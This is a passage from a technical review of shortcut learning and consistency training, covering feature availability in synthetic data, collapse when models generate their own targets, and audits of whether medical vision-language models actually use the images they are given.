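There is less evidence on skewed labels. In the worked example with two wordings, skew lowers the consistency weight at which a constant answer has the lowest loss, but this was calculated from the loss, not observed in training. Among the eight cases, only the truth-probe studies tested skewed training data directly. Their probes did worse when every training solution was correct, but not when every one was wrong. The medical model answered "yes" to everything after training with a loss that contained no labels, so skewed labels can't have rewarded that answer. Skew does make the failure harder to notice from accuracy alone.

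### Features that are easy to use

The next condition is that some feature is easier to use than the intended one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it.

They made artificial data in which each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with variance 1 and centre yμ. Its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

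ρ = P( sign(z) = y ) = Φ(μ)

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. They multiplied each hidden number by an amplification a, spread it along a random direction in a list of 100 numbers, and added the two lists. The network saw only the sum. A larger a makes a feature more available without making it any more predictive.

Hermann and colleagues then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the more available one. They also relied too heavily on a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% when its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. This bias increased with the number of layers and was small in networks with only linear units.

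In their theory for wide two-layer networks, a network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature dominates once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. A feature with a predictivity of only 60% has μ = 0.25 and needs about five times the amplification of the 90% feature. In a linear network, amplification doesn't affect this comparison. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the two features appears only in a ninth derivative, so the theory predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to, but not by how much.

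The same preference appeared in images. When the label depended on the colours of a circle and a square, a standard network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Removing patches of the background, or removing its colour, made the drop smaller.

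These networks were trained with labels and no consistency loss, but the results fit contrastive training well, where a network ignored a digit when the one beside it was three times as wide. A consistency loss discourages features that differ between the views, and availability may then determine which of the shared features the network learns. Availability doesn't explain the digit classifiers as well, because training penalised them for using the decisive strokes whether or not the alternative was easier to learn.

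Availability is difficult to measure outside artificial data. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues infer that the background is more available because models use it more than its predictivity justifies. Explaining that same behaviour by availability would be circular, though their changes to the background provide some independent evidence. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define uniquely than predictivity, and uses the number of bits that a feature combines as a stand-in. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calculates availability from a mathematical approximation of the network, and finds it higher for shortcut labels than for the true labels on real datasets. The researchers had found those shortcut labels by hand, so the comparison doesn't show how common such labels are. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary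 Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature, and that testing a model on examples where the two features indicate different labels shows which one it relies on.

The amount of data also affects whether a model learns a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and of the labels that the rule leaves uncertain. Suppose a simple rule takes 20 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per example, while a better rule takes 500 bits and leaves 0.1. The simple rule gives the shorter total below 1,200 examples, and the better rule gives the shorter total above that. More data can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut. The paper also identifies situations where more data lets a network learn complicated but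 unreliable cues.

With a consistency loss alone, extra data would not produce the first of these effects. A constant output is very simple to describe and has zero loss on any number of examples, so adding examples never gives the better rule an advantage. This may partly explain why majority voting collapsed on a large collection of problems but not on a small one, where the votes soon became unanimous.

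### Views that contain evidence and targets that move

Sometimes altering the input changes the right answer, as it did for some of the digits and would for rewordings that reversed the meaning of a medical question. Better optimisation can't fix this, because meeting the objective requires some wrong answers.

The hints are less clear-cut, because discounting them was reasonable given how often they were wrong in training, but may be harmful with more reliable users. This condition also can't explain the total collapses, because SimSiam used the same crops with and without the stop-gradient, and ordinary majority voting doesn't alter the question.

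The last condition is that the model produces its own targets, and the danger comes when those targets can change as the model trains. In majority voting, a model that changes its answers also changes the votes that reward them. BCT and ACT also use answers or activations from the model, but they take them from a frozen copy, which discourages a constant output. Fixing the majority votes before training kept the reasoning model stable, and using a slowly updated teacher also helped.

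Freezing the targets doesn't guarantee that they are good. Consistency training usually increased sycophancy in models that were already sycophantic. The digit classifiers failed even though their targets came entirely from human labels.

### Models that ignore images without consistency training

Image-text models can ignore images even without consistency training, so a high rate of unchanged answers does not by itself show that the consistency loss caused a model to ignore its images.

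Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. One was the original model. The other two had further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, either on medical questions without images or on questions with them. The researchers replaced each image with a plain grey one, and then with a different image from the same benchmark. Their follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, adds results with no image at all:

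| Version | Accuracy, right image | Accuracy, grey image | Accuracy, shuffled image | Accuracy, no image | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 39.8% |

The version trained with images changed its answers least when the image changed. On PMC-VQA, the benchmark family it had trained on, its accuracy was 7 points above the original model's with the right image and 19 points above with a grey or shuffled image. Much of what it learned there seems to have come from the text. But each benchmark contributed only 100 questions, and the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

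It is also unclear what "shuffled" means. Zafar and colleagues describe a shuffled image as a different image. The follow-up paper gives the same figures but describes it as the original image with its patches scrambled. Scrambling keeps the original's colours and textures, so the two descriptions imply different tests.

On VQA-RAD, another of the benchmarks, two of their measures support opposite conclusions about image use. After training with images, the share of answers that changed with the image fell from 43% to 29%, but the accuracy gap between right and shuffled images widened from 9 points to 17. Zafar and colleagues interpret the smaller share as a loss of image use and suggest that better text shortcuts could explain the wider gap. But a shortcut based only on text would give the same answer with either image, so it can't create the gap. The trained model may instead have changed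 its answer less often but gained more accuracy from the right image when it did.

The follow-up also describes CORAL, a model trained with a reward for a correct answer and a bonus if its answer differed on a similar image with a different correct answer. CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 12.5. Yet it kept 69.8% of its answers when the images were shuffled, compared with 51.8% for the original. The bonus rewards any difference between the two answers, even if the second is wrong. The follow-up also reports some overlap between its training and test benchmarks.

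A larger audit of chest X-ray questions found image neglect in models as their developers had released them. In the June 2026 version of the audit, Lotfinia and colleagues tested nine systems on 2,575 yes/no questions and classed three as ignoring the image, one as unstable and five as using it. Two of the three were language models that received no image and served as controls. The third, LLaVA-Med-7B, received the X-ray but answered "yes" to almost everything. MedGemma-4B behaved the same way after consistency training without labels, so the cause can't be identified from this behavior alone.

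One text-only control answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, more than either of the two medical image-text models. The best system, Gemma-4-26B, scored 66.2%. For the five systems that used the image, between 17.9% and 24.7% of correct answers changed when Lotfinia and colleagues substituted another patient's X-ray with the same label. But the right answer is the same for both X-rays, so a system that read them perfectly would never change its answer.

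Lotfinia and colleagues' later revision of the audit corrects this by adding X-rays with the opposite label. It covers 2,548 questions and eight systems, but not GPT-5. The four systems that used the image changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the label changed, and 18% to 26% when it stayed the same. The unstable system, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 15.0% and 13.6% respectively, so its answers hardly depended on the label.

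The revision also explains why the text-only model did so well. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions in which the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On 1,400 questions with a near-even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%. On the questions that required the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions. A better reader could still have got much more from the X-rays. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

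To attribute image neglect to a consistency loss, researchers need to compare the model with one trained on the same data without that loss. The chart study made this comparison for accuracy but not for image use. The four-category test of medical models measured reliance on the image, but it compared the trained adapters with the base models, not with adapters trained on labels alone.

### What each test can miss

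Counting how often a model gives each answer is the easiest test, and it would immediately reveal the collapse in LLaVA-Med-7B. The count has to use only the final answers, because the text around them can vary even after a collapse. The test can't detect feature suppression, which leaves the outputs varied.

Removing the input tests whether a model can answer without it, but the result depends on how the model reacts when the input is missing. With no X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. When a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, the image-text models that normally used the image answered "no" whenever they answered. They therefore kept their correct "no" answers, but this is little evidence of how they had reached those answers from the real X-rays.

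The test's result also depends on what replaces the input. In the Qwen2.5-VL-7B results, removing the image lowered accuracy by 22 points for the original model and 4 points for the image-trained version, which suggests that training greatly reduced image use. Substituting a grey image lowered accuracy by 13 and 12.5 points respectively, which suggests that training barely changed image use.

Replacing an image with another one avoids giving the model an unusual blank input. But even when researchers choose the replacements by label, the test can't show which part of the image the model used. For example, if X-rays from one hospital contain a metal token and show pneumonia more often, a swap can change both the token and the signs of pneumonia. Lotfinia and colleagues chose replacements by label but didn't match the direction of the X-ray beam. When they kept only replacements with the same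 beam direction as the original, the four systems' responses still depended on the label, so beam direction can't be the whole explanation.

Editing only the evidence is a more specific test. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region a radiologist had marked, and the three image-text models that used the image changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. A simple classifier built on image features alone changed only 6.3%, although it responded more strongly to opposite-label swaps than any other system. It may have relied on signs of disease elsewhere in the X-ray, so a small response to masking doesn't prove that a model ignores the image.

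The test also needs a control for the black box itself. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 5.6% of its correct answers when Lotfinia and colleagues put a box of the same size in a far corner, and 15.3% when they put it at a comparable place in the chest, usually the mirror image of the marked region. Drawing a new image from code can avoid the box, but an edit may leave other traces, such as a chart legend with no matching curves.

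The equivalent of a swap for hints is to give correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, ideally on the same questions. The test also needs suggestions backed by arguments the model can check, some sound and some unsound, to show whether the model would accept a valid correction.

### Stability and sensitivity together

Suppose researchers ask two models 100 questions about X-rays. They reword each question without changing its meaning, and separately replace each X-ray with one that has the opposite answer:

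| Model | Answer stays the same after rewording | Answer changes with the opposite X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| A: usually reads the X-ray | 90% | 85% |
| B: always answers "yes" | 100% | 0% |

The first column alone is misleading because it makes B look better. The second column alone is also misleading, because an erratic model also changes its answers often. A model that answers at random changes its answer half the time in both tests.

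Averaging the two columns doesn't help, since B and the random model both get 50%. Lotfinia and colleagues similarly combine results from their two kinds of swap, adding the share of correct answers that survive a same-label swap to the share that change under an opposite-label swap, then subtracting 100. On this score, A would get 75, while B and the random model would both get 0. This separates a useful model from the other two, but you still need the individual columns to tell whether a zero comes from a fixed answer or an erratic one.

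Real models differ in the same way. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) tested nine models that score how well a caption matches a photograph. Lee reworded captions without changing their meaning, and separately changed one word for an object, colour or number to make the caption wrong. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and the large SigLIP model were about equally stable under rewording; their scores shifted by an average of 0.010 and 0.013. But OpenCLIP scored the original caption above the wrong one 90.8% of the time, while SigLIP did so only 53.8%, close to chance.

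A model could be both stable and sensitive. EVA02-CLIP had the smallest average shift, 0.005, and scored the original caption higher than the incorrect one 89.6% of the time. One of the smaller SigLIP models did badly on both measures, with a shift of 0.055 and a rate of 47.4%. These shifts are only roughly comparable, because models' scores can span different ranges. Testing the two properties separately can also overstate how well a model does. When Lee reworded the captions before making them wrong, the smaller of OpenAI's two CLIP models scored the original higher 74.7% of the time, down from 86.6% without the rewording.
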